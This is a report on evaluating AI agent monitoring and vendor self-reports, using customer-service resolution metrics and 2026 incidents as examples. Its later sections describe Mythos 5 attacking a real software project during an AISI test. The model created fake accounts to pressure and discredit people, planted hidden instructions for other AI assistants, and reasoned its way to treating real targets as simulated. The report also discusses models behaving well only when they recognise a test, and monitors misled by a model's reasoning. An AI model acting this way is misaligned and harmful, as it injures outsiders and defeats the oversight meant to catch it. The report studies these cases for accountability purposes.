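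Even attentive people can miss errors in work that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A green tick on a dashboard, or an employee's assurance that a refund looks fine, is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct.

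A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain some of that gain.

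The shop could occasionally place an invented refund request with a known error in the approval queue and tell the employee afterwards whether they caught it. This would also measure how often the approval step catches errors. The invented requests must not reach the payment provider, and the dashboard should exclude them from its other figures.

Showing reviewers more clearly what an agent did may not make their judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.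 A dashboard for reviewing refund requests should therefore show the delivery date, the price and any earlier refunds before the agent's explanation.

### What happens when a metric becomes a target?

Goodhart's law holds that when people are under pressure to improve a measure, it tends to stop indicating what it did before. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants named this a major challenge in monitoring, even for organisations that balance their incentives carefully.

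Suppose staff take over 120 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily runs. In 60 of these the refund exceeds $100, and in the other 60 the customer asks for a person. The shop promises the vendor a bonus if the takeover rate falls from 12% to 8%. The vendor changes the prompt so that the agent offers twice to solve the problem itself before transferring a customer. Forty customers a day give up, so the rate falls to 8% and the vendor earns its bonus. If half of those customers had valid claims, 20 people a day don't get a refund they were owed.

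Before the bonus, a falling takeover rate was some evidence that the agent was handling more requests, but afterwards the vendor could lower the rate without improving the agent. The shop can limit the damage by also tracking how many customers ask for a person and never reach one. It should base any bonus on a random sample of runs, including abandoned conversations, that its own reviewers grade. The vendor should not know in advance which runs the reviewers will read.

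The Dutch trial shows how a score can improve without a matching improvement in results, even when nobody games it. In units that received suggested actions, the share of patient-shifts in which staff measured pain rose from 67.5% to 83.1%. Among shifts with a measurement, the share with acceptable pain scores stayed at about 87%. The main score counted pain management as adequate only if staff had measured the pain, so measuring more often could raise the score without any patient feeling better. Neither group improved significantly on the two indicators of pain itself.

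### Do dashboards improve safety or quality?

There is little direct evidence that monitoring tools make AI systems safer or better. In the 94-source review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 of the 78 approaches and tools have no formal evaluation, and only nine have been evaluated in live production. The more rigorous work is mostly academic. Eight of those nine come from academic publications, while 42 of the 45 unevaluated ones come from tool websites and other non-academic material.

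The evidence is weakest for agents and other generative AI systems. Of the 50 sources that cover generative AI, 33 are tool websites. Coralogix, for example, advertises that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but wide use doesn't show that the product catches failures. Sentry reports that one customer, Anthropic, where more than 600 engineers use Sentry's product, resolves incidents 20% to 30% faster. That is closer to the evidence a buyer needs, but the review lists it among claims that lack a formal evaluation.

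Existing evaluations mostly measure whether a tool detects known faults and how quickly it runs. Few examine what staff do with an alert or whether customers benefit. The tools also offer much more help with detecting and reporting problems than with diagnosing and fixing them. The most frequently reported challenge was finding the cause of a fault across several components (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30).

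The Dutch trial can't show whether a dashboard helps, because both groups had one. The 4.8-point rise in the dashboard-only units might have happened without it. To show that a dashboard improves refund decisions, a study would have to compare shops that have one with similar shops that don't. A vendor with many customers could give the dashboard to a random half of them first, then use ledgers and human review to compare wrong refunds between the two groups.

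A single shop can at least test whether its own dashboard leads to action. Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults and measuring the whole response, including how long detection takes and whether the repair works. The refund shop could make the payment tool time out in a test copy of its systems, without warning the staff on duty. It could then record how many minutes pass before the alarm goes off, somebody opens the affected runs, and the finance manager disables refunds.

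## What do vendors report about their own agents?

When the refund shop chooses an agent, it relies largely on self-reports, which are statements a vendor makes about its own product that nobody else has checked. The shop can't test the figures in a vendor's brochure by causing a fault on purpose, as it can with its own dashboard. How far the shop should trust a self-report depends mostly on whether anyone else holds records that could prove it wrong.

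| Self-report | What it discloses | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Status page | Outages and slowdowns in the vendor's systems | Deployers whose own requests failed |
| Customer dashboard | Speed, cost and outcomes for one deployer's runs | The deployer, from its ledger and complaints |
| Marketing claim | A result that the vendor chose to advertise | Individual customers, each for its own share of the data |
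| System card | A developer's tests of a model or agent, usually from before release | Researchers who can test the same version |
| Risk report | A developer's case that it has limited the dangers of its models | Staff, and reviewers with access to unpublished evidence |
| Incident account | What failed, when, and how the company responded | Affected customers for the symptoms, mostly insiders for the cause |

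The shop can compare its customer dashboard with its payment ledger the same day. A status page is also easy to contradict, but it covers only the vendor's own systems, so it can stay green while the payment provider rejects every refund. An advertised average over thousands of companies is much harder to check because only the vendor holds all the data. Incident accounts can contain facts no outsider could find. For example, customers noticed Claude's worse answers in August 2025, but only Anthropic could trace them to three separate faults.

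### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Little of this material is public for most agents, according to the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They used language models to search for candidates, found 95 and kept 30. Each agent had to act with enough independence and show a sign of wide impact, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. The 30 agents include 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows.

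Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each researcher covered the same fields for every agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded and four made substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries. Information was missing most often for business agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks, but some of those nine had no published safety results.

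Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards about the agent itself, although one of the paper's case studies lists only two products with such a card. The subjects in ChatGPT Agent's card include jailbreaks (attempts to talk the system out of its rules), invented facts, fairness and dangerous capabilities. Vendors of business agents tend to publish security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that tried to break into its Breeze agents but gives no method or results.

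An empty field doesn't show that a company skipped a test. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or shown them only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. It may also have published them somewhere the researchers missed, though it could then have sent a link during the four weeks. A buyer who needs the results should ask the company for them before drawing conclusions from the empty field.

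The entries in the AI Agent Index are current to 31 December 2025. The Index's website still carried that edition in June 2026, and its *Further Details* page invites corrections. A buyer in December 2026 would need to check the current documents for any agent on the list.

### How vendors define a resolution

Vendors of customer-service agents most often advertise the resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent settles without help from a human employee. They define "settles" differently, and Zendesk, itself a vendor of customer-service software, says the definitions vary wildly.

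The table compares four vendors' documentation: the help pages of Fin and Zendesk, HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*. Fin is the name of both an agent and the company that makes it, formerly Intercom. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it had agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion.

| Vendor | A conversation counts as resolved if | When the customer goes silent | Payment |
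|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more | Counts after 24 hours | $0.99 per resolution |
| Zendesk | The customer asks for no further help and no employee takes over | After 72 hours an LLM judge labels it "verified" or "contained", and both count | Per verified resolution |
| HubSpot | The agent cites a source or takes an action, and the customer doesn't ask for a person | Counts after 72 hours | $0.50 per resolution |
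| Atlassian | The agent gives a complete answer, nobody takes over, and an LLM judge agrees | The judge decides | Free for now, per resolution later |

Fin charges when a customer leaves frustrated with its answer, unless it detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question.

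At HubSpot, only a customer's request for a person keeps a conversation from counting as resolved. If an employee sees a bad answer and steps in unasked, the conversation can still count as resolved. After 72 hours without a message from the customer, later complaints and requests for a person don't change the result.

Zendesk and Atlassian use a judge to separate customers who got help from those who gave up. This is better than counting every customer who stops replying as helped, but neither definition includes the judge's error rates, so a buyer can't tell how many unhelped customers the judge counts as helped.

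Fin also charges for some handovers to staff, even though they aren't resolutions. The $0.99 charge applies when its agent completes a procedure that the deployer set up to end with a handover. If the refund agent collected the details of a $250 claim and then passed the claim to an employee under such a procedure, the shop would pay for both the agent's work and the employee's.

Even Intercom has misstated these rules. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest objected to how Fin assumes that a problem is solved. In its reply, Intercom admitted that it had told customers at a public event that they would not pay if an employee replied after Fin's answer, when in fact they might. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by the company that handles Intercom's billing, describes customers as paying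 only when a user confirms that the answer worked. That may have been the rule when Fin launched in 2023, but the current billing page has a different one.

### One set of conversations, several rates

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 conversations in a week (all figures are illustrative). In 420 of them the customer confirms that the problem is solved, in 230 the customer stops replying, and the other 350 go to staff. The resolution rate is 65% if silence counts as success and 42% if only confirmed solutions count.

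Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people the agent helped. If the shop follows up and finds that 60% of the silent customers got what they needed, that adds 138 to the 420, and the rate is 55.8%. At $0.99 per resolution, with silent customers counted as resolved, the shop pays $643.50, including about $91 for the 92 silent customers the agent didn't help.

The follow-up can be small. If the shop establishes what happened to a random 100 of the 230 silent customers, the margin of error on the overall rate is about ±2 points. Getting an answer for all 100 is difficult, because people who ignored the agent may ignore a survey too. For customers who don't answer, the shop can check whether a refund arrived and whether they wrote again.

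Even the 42% could be too high, because Fin counts a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation. The customer with the broken lamp would probably have thanked the agent when it promised $40, before the transfer failed.

The choice of denominator can change the resolution rate as much as the treatment of silence does. In summer 2026, Fin removed from the denominator any conversation in which its agent was active but had no opportunity to answer, for example because a rule sent the topic straight to staff. In the company's own example, the agent is active in 750 of 1,000 conversations, has the opportunity to answer 500 and resolves 250. The new denominator raises its resolution rate from 33% (250 of 750) to 50% (250 of 500). The share of all conversations that it resolves, which Fin calls the automation rate, stays at 25%.

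The new formula reasonably leaves out questions the agent never got to answer, since it can't fail at those, but this makes the agent look more useful to the shop than it is. If 150 of the shop's 350 escalations were large refunds that went to staff before the agent could answer, the rate with silence included would be 650 out of 850, or 76%. The same week could produce figures from 42% to 76%, depending on the definition.

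Until May 2026, the rate Zendesk displayed included only verified resolutions. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), it now also includes contained conversations, which ended without a request for more help but failed the judge's check. If the judge verified 580 of the shop's 650 apparent successes, the change would raise the displayed rate from 58% to 65%, though the shop would still pay only for the 580.

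Zendesk warned customers that their rates might rise, and it recalculated up to two years of past conversations under the new statuses. This keeps the trend line consistent, but a manager who compares today's chart with a printout from April could mistake the effect of the new formula for better performance. Fin let customers switch between the old and new figures on its standard dashboards until 3 August, and it keeps the old metrics available for custom reports.

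### Advertised rates

Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* advertises an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 8,000 customers. It warns that different definitions can change reported rates by 20 to 30 percentage points, and advises buyers to ask whether a vendor counts inactivity as a resolution. It also claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions". The company's billing page contradicts this, because its definition of a resolution includes cases where a frustrated customer leaves without complaining.

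Fin doesn't specify how it calculates its average, and the method can change the result considerably. Suppose nine small shops have 100 conversations each and a resolution rate of 80%, while one large shop has 9,100 conversations and a rate of 50%. The average across companies is 77%, but the agent resolved only 53% of all conversations. HubSpot claims that its agent resolves 65% of conversations across more than 8,000 customers. Fin's reported average is 11 points higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the companies use different rules and serve different customers.

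A vendor can also advertise its best result instead of its average. An older case study from Anthropic, whose model Fin used at the time, is titled *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* but gives the average as 51% further down. Both figures may be accurate, but a typical buyer should have expected a rate closer to 51%.

In September 2026, Outlearn, a competing vendor, reviewed the public claims of twelve other companies and added its own data as a thirteenth entry. Jovanović reports in *The AI resolution rate gap* that ten of the twelve companies published resolution rates, ranging from 60% to 98%. Only three of those ten defined what counted as a resolution, and none gave the number of conversations behind its percentage.

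Jovanović then did a recount of 29,003 conversations from Outlearn's own customers. The agent had closed 45.9% of them without human help, staff had taken over 5.7%, and the visitor had left or stopped replying in the remaining 48.4%. Counting all of these abandoned conversations as successes would raise the rate to 94.3%. The reported rate can therefore depend heavily on how a vendor counts them, though this recount comes from a company that benefits from casting doubt on its rivals' figures. The true rate may not be 45.9% either, because an agent can close a conversation without solving the problem. Jovanović concedes that Outlearn's lower figure could also mean its agent is worse.

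### What payment per resolution rewards

Payment per resolution gives a vendor a good reason to improve its agent, because it usually earns nothing when a conversation goes to staff. It also makes some failures profitable: under Fin's rules, the company earns 99 cents when a dissatisfied customer gives up, but nothing when the customer insists on a person. A vendor that charges for every conversation doesn't have this incentive, but it can advertise a generous definition of a resolution without customers disputing the bill. Fin makes a similar argument for its own pricing.

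The number of resolutions on an invoice is usually better evidence than the rate in an advertisement, because the deployer pays for each resolution and has a reason to challenge mistakes. Since May 2026, Zendesk has let customers see which tickets it counted as resolved, so they can read the conversations they were billed for (Zendesk, 2026).

Intercom's own researchers acknowledge the conflict of interest. *Was that helpful?* (2025) explains that detecting resolutions directly affects the company's revenue, and that Intercom charges customers unfairly when it mistakes a bad experience for a good one. The paper also reports error rates for the language model that Intercom then used to classify customers' replies. On a sample of 5,000 English exchanges, with Claude Sonnet 4's labels as the reference, the model recognised about 77% of the negative feedback, and about 77% of the replies it labelled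 negative were also negative in the reference.

There were about as many missed complaints as false alarms, so the total number of negative labels was about right even though many individual labels were wrong. A deployer could therefore receive a fair bill overall while the agent abandoned some customers who still needed help. The reference labels came from a language model, so the real error rates could be higher or lower.

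### When to believe a self-report

The best argument for self-reports is that vendors have data nobody else has. Intercom could draw on conversations from thousands of businesses that had consented to this use, whereas an outside researcher would have to ask each business for access. Vendors can also correct their documentation the day a product changes. The AI Agent Index came out within two months of its cut-off date, but by December 2026 its entries are almost a year old.

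A vendor that invents a figure also risks legal claims from customers who relied on it. That risk deters fabrication more than selective reporting, because a vendor can choose the most favourable metric, period and denominator without writing anything false. "Up to 86%" is true if a single customer reached 86%, and a 76% average may be accurate under a definition that counts silence as success.

A vendor can choose which results to publish. Fin reports that its agent resolved 73% of conversations in tests run by customers, compared with 49% and 50% for two competitors, but it gives no sample sizes. A reader can't tell how many of these tests customers ran or whether Fin lost any of them.

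Disclosures that hurt the vendor deserve more trust, because the vendor had little to gain by inventing them. Examples include Intercom's report of classifier errors and GitLab's list of missing metrics. But admitting one fault doesn't show that a company has disclosed the others.

Deployers are often best placed to show that a resolution rate is wrong, and the few who have described their checks got very different results. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a customer who reviewed 100 tickets under an older definition found that about 30% were not resolved. On Intercom's forum, evidueMaker (2026) asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether anyone had compared Fin's resolutions with email and phone records. One user with about 2,000 conversations a month reported finding only a handful of wrong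 resolutions, mostly after answers the user considered good. Nobody in the thread gave a rate from a full comparison, and evidueMaker was considering building a product to make such comparisons.

Another participant in the thread described how to do the comparison. The refund shop would export the conversations that the vendor counted as resolved, then use customers' email addresses and phone numbers to find those who contacted the shop through another channel within 72 hours and within seven days. Someone would need to read a sample of the matches, because some customers will have made contact about a new problem. The shop should also check every promised refund against its payment ledger, which would reveal the customer who thanked the agent for a $40 refund that never arrived.

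## What happens when outsiders check a vendor's account?

A shop can check a resolution rate against its own records, but many of a vendor's claims concern things that no single customer records, such as how an update changed the agent or how the underlying model behaves on long tasks. In 2026 users, researchers and a government institute checked several such claims. Sometimes they found facts the vendor had missed, and sometimes they drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. The distinction matters to buyers because better records can settle a dispute about facts, but buyers have to weigh each side's reasons when the dispute is about judgement.

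### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its programming agent, had become worse. As in August 2025, it struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, made the most detailed complaint on 2 April. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she analysed 6,852 sessions with 234,760 tool calls and blamed updates from February. Claw Times gives some of her measurements. The average number of times the agent read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected the agent stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission recorded no cases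 before 8 March, then an average of 10 a day until the end of the month.

Laurenzo needed no special access because the sessions were her own team's. She described their work as very consistent, so a change in the tasks is less likely to explain the results. But the sessions all came from one team, and a count of zero before 8 March is informative only if the script was already running. Her measurements describe how the agent worked, so they can't show how much more of its code was wrong. An agent that reads less before editing could be more efficient, although Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests suggest that skipped reading often goes with missed defects.

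On 23 April, three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the decline to three changes in the product. The last column of the table gives a reason an outside benchmark might miss each change.

| Change | In effect | Result | Why a benchmark might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | The model reasoned less unless the user chose a higher setting | The benchmark may set the effort level itself |
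| Fault in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's pause, the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning for the rest of the session | Benchmark tasks seldom pause for an hour |
| Length limits in the instructions | 16 to 20 April | Shorter messages, but worse code | Four days may yield too few runs |

The users were right that the product had gotten worse, and they noticed before Anthropic's tests detected it. Some had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the second fault caused this, because each time a request dropped old reasoning, the system also had to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused.

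Laurenzo's dates only partly fit Anthropic's explanation. Her count of bad stops began to rise four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort, but she dated the decline to February, when nothing on Anthropic's list happened. Either the decline started later than she thought, or the list is incomplete. Customers can't easily find out which, because a company can change settings on its own servers without leaving a record they can inspect.

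Anthropic correctly identified causes that no user could have found from session logs alone. The reasoning fault had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the engineers, who took more than a week to find it. Anthropic also reports that its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, was unaffected. So people who said that "Claude" had got worse were right about Claude Code, but probably wrong if they meant the model itself.

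The account also contains admissions that support the users. Anthropic knew from its tests that lowering the default effort would slightly reduce intelligence and make answers much faster. It announced the change in the product and later called it the wrong trade-off. It had also tested the length limits internally for several weeks without seeing a decline. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed instructions one at a time.

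Outside benchmark trackers rerun a set of coding tasks and publish how many the agent passes. A small tracker has too few runs to confirm a change of that size. Suppose one runs 50 tasks a day and the agent normally passes 60%. The margin of error on a single day's result is about ±14 percentage points, so a day at 48% would not be unusual. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the refund agent, the tracker would need about 4,230 runs before the change and as many after it to confirm a fall from 60% to 57%. At 50 runs a day, that is about 85 days on each side, but the length limits were in place for only four days.

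Repeating the same tasks helps, but if a fifth of the results change between attempts, the comparison still needs about 1,740 pairs of results, or 35 days of testing after the change. Over the 34 days of lower default effort, the tracker would have collected 1,700 runs, enough to reliably detect a fall of about 5 points when compared with 1,700 earlier runs. A tracker of this size could support a claim that Claude Code had become much worse for a month, but not a claim about one bad day or a small decline.

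Steady tracker results would not have refuted the users either. If the tracker called the model through the API, it measured a system that Anthropic says never changed. If it ran Claude Code on short tasks one after another, it would rarely have triggered the reasoning fault, however many runs it did. Laurenzo's sessions were better evidence on this point because they came from real work, with its pauses and long conversations.

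Anthropic reversed all three changes, reset customers' usage limits and credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples. It also promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, and to gradually introduce any changes that might reduce quality. Anthropic had promised checks after the faults of 2025, and the new commitments extend them to the software and settings around the model, where the 2026 problems arose.

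### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Session logs are little help in checking a claim about a danger that may not have occurred yet. When a developer makes such a claim in a risk report, an outsider can instead check whether the evidence supports it. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way.

On 8 May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report, the one on the risks of using AI to automate research and development. METR found the section inadequately supported. That finding concerns the argument, so it would hold even if the section's conclusion were true.

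The refund shop could reach the same kind of verdict about its own vendor. Suppose the vendor says that its agent can safely handle refunds above $100 because it passed all 30 of its test cases. The shop could accept all 30 results and still reject the conclusion, because 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The vendor could answer this objection with more tests or a weaker claim, but not by repeating that the agent has never failed.

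The review also came at least two months after the February report, which was late for anyone who relied on that report. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April. An outside review of a fast-changing system may therefore describe a version that the developer has already replaced, although a weakness it finds in the developer's argument can still apply to the next report.

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. It has since reviewed the August 2026 report's sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and automated research (5 November). Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Reviewing the same subject again lets readers compare the reviews and see whether the developer has dealt with earlier objections. But a company can't fairly cite a review of one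 section as approval of the whole report.

### A joint assessment of four companies

Reviewers of a published report start from what the company chose to write. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead started with its own question and asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for evidence. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

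Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw written reasoning. Each company also gave METR unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was advancing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity.

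METR concluded that between mid-February and mid-March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, meaning able to survive serious efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Its conclusion is about what the agents could plausibly have done and does not show that any of them did it.

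The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, when it had to submit certain reports for approval. However, METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its unpublished information could appear in public. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states in its summary that nothing important to the conclusions is missing, except where noted.

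METR acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main points, and readers can't see where. A company could also leave the project unannounced before it approved any of its information for publication, so more than the four listed companies may have taken part at the start. If a company with worrying results had withdrawn, the report would make the industry look safer than it was, and outsiders couldn't correct for this.

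The need to keep good relations with the companies also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. This matters little to a regulator interested in the industry as a whole, but comparisons are what a buyer choosing between two vendors most needs.

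Despite these limits, the finding that the companies' own agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment is fairly credible, because the companies had little reason to push for it. The finding that such deployments would not be highly robust deserves more caution, since it depends partly on what the companies told METR about their safeguards.

### Does the record contain all the misbehaviour?

An outside assessment that relies on a company's record of its AI agents' past misbehaviour will be too favourable if the record is incomplete. In October 2026 METR proposed testing whether such a record understates the risk. That month it also warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as they would any security-critical system. METR and Redwood Research staff have stress-tested the internal agent monitoring at Anthropic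 and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities.

A record can also be incomplete because nobody searched in the right place. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, it found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. METR's request thus led Anthropic to correct its account before METR had examined anything.

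Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses little. A search that misses half of all incidents would find four out of four about 6% of the time, and the engineers already knew what these four looked like. A stronger test would be to hide invented incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search. If they found 40 out of 50, the search would be missing about a fifth, and finding four real incidents would suggest there were about five in total.

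A model's explanations can also mislead a monitor. In one of the four incidents, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later tried monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

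### Two accounts of the July 2026 test incident

Mythos 5 was also central to a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This time, the outside evaluator was running the test itself. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had given agents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, it had allowed them to use the internet and turned off some safety filters.

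AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 such runs among Mythos 5's 43, or 21% (range roughly 11% to 35%). This rate applies only to this exercise under these settings.

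In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI programming assistants. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had no part in the test, recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer. The agent then used another fake account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer did not accept the code.

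Each organisation that investigated had an interest in the result, since AISI had designed the exercise and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI admitted in August that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Anthropic called that day for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October, it was describing the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

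The two organisations published their analyses on 23 October. They agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models tested and that the missing safeguards do not excuse its behaviour. The teams shared and discussed their findings during the work, so their conclusions are not fully independent. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions.

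AISI mainly wanted to know whether the model had attacked a real person because it had good reason to think that person was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) restarted the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. A long run exceeds what a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

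With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say in most of its answers that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 30%. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that it understood the limits and wrongly expected it to respect them.

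Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid reason they catalogued supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they could not test that idea without access to the training process.

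Anthropic does have that access, and when it studied separate incidents of its own in September, it searched its training data and examined the models' internal activity. It found similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning but no definite cause. AISI's advantage was that it could test models from more than one developer under the same conditions and publish the results side by side.

For this comparison Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

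| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Several of these figures have limitations. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have gone further. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is a single run out of 300. The researchers used Opus 5 to classify all the runs, including its own. At rates this low, a few grading errors could change the result considerably.

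The two organisations disagree about why Anthropic's newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic had suggested in September that new training exercises had reduced biased reasoning. AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and that the newer models were much more likely to suspect one. The newer models may therefore have behaved well only because they recognised the test.

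AISI's caution is better supported, because its data can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic's own figures are another reason for caution about the improvement. In its simulated version of the Python library incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30%. AISI's rates for those newer models were 1% or less. The two tests counted different actions in different scenarios, so neither result refutes the other. But a buyer who had seen only AISI's table would have thought the newer models much safer than they appeared in the vendor's own test.

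AISI also changed its practices, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR for further review, which is sensible because AISI and Anthropic were both investigating events they had taken part in.

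### New facts and different judgements

Laurenzo's measurements and AISI's discovery of the July attacks provided new facts. Each led to specific corrections, such as a restored setting or a restricted connection, and other people could check the evidence. The vendor still had to supply part of the explanation. Laurenzo could show that the agent read less code, but only Anthropic could connect this to its default settings.

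METR's verdict on the February report and the dispute over the newer models are both matters of judgement. More transcripts of the same kind would not resolve them, and the vendor can reasonably continue to disagree. A reviewer's judgement is most useful when the reviewer states what evidence would change it. In the dispute over the newer models, that evidence would be how the models behave in situations they don't recognise as tests.

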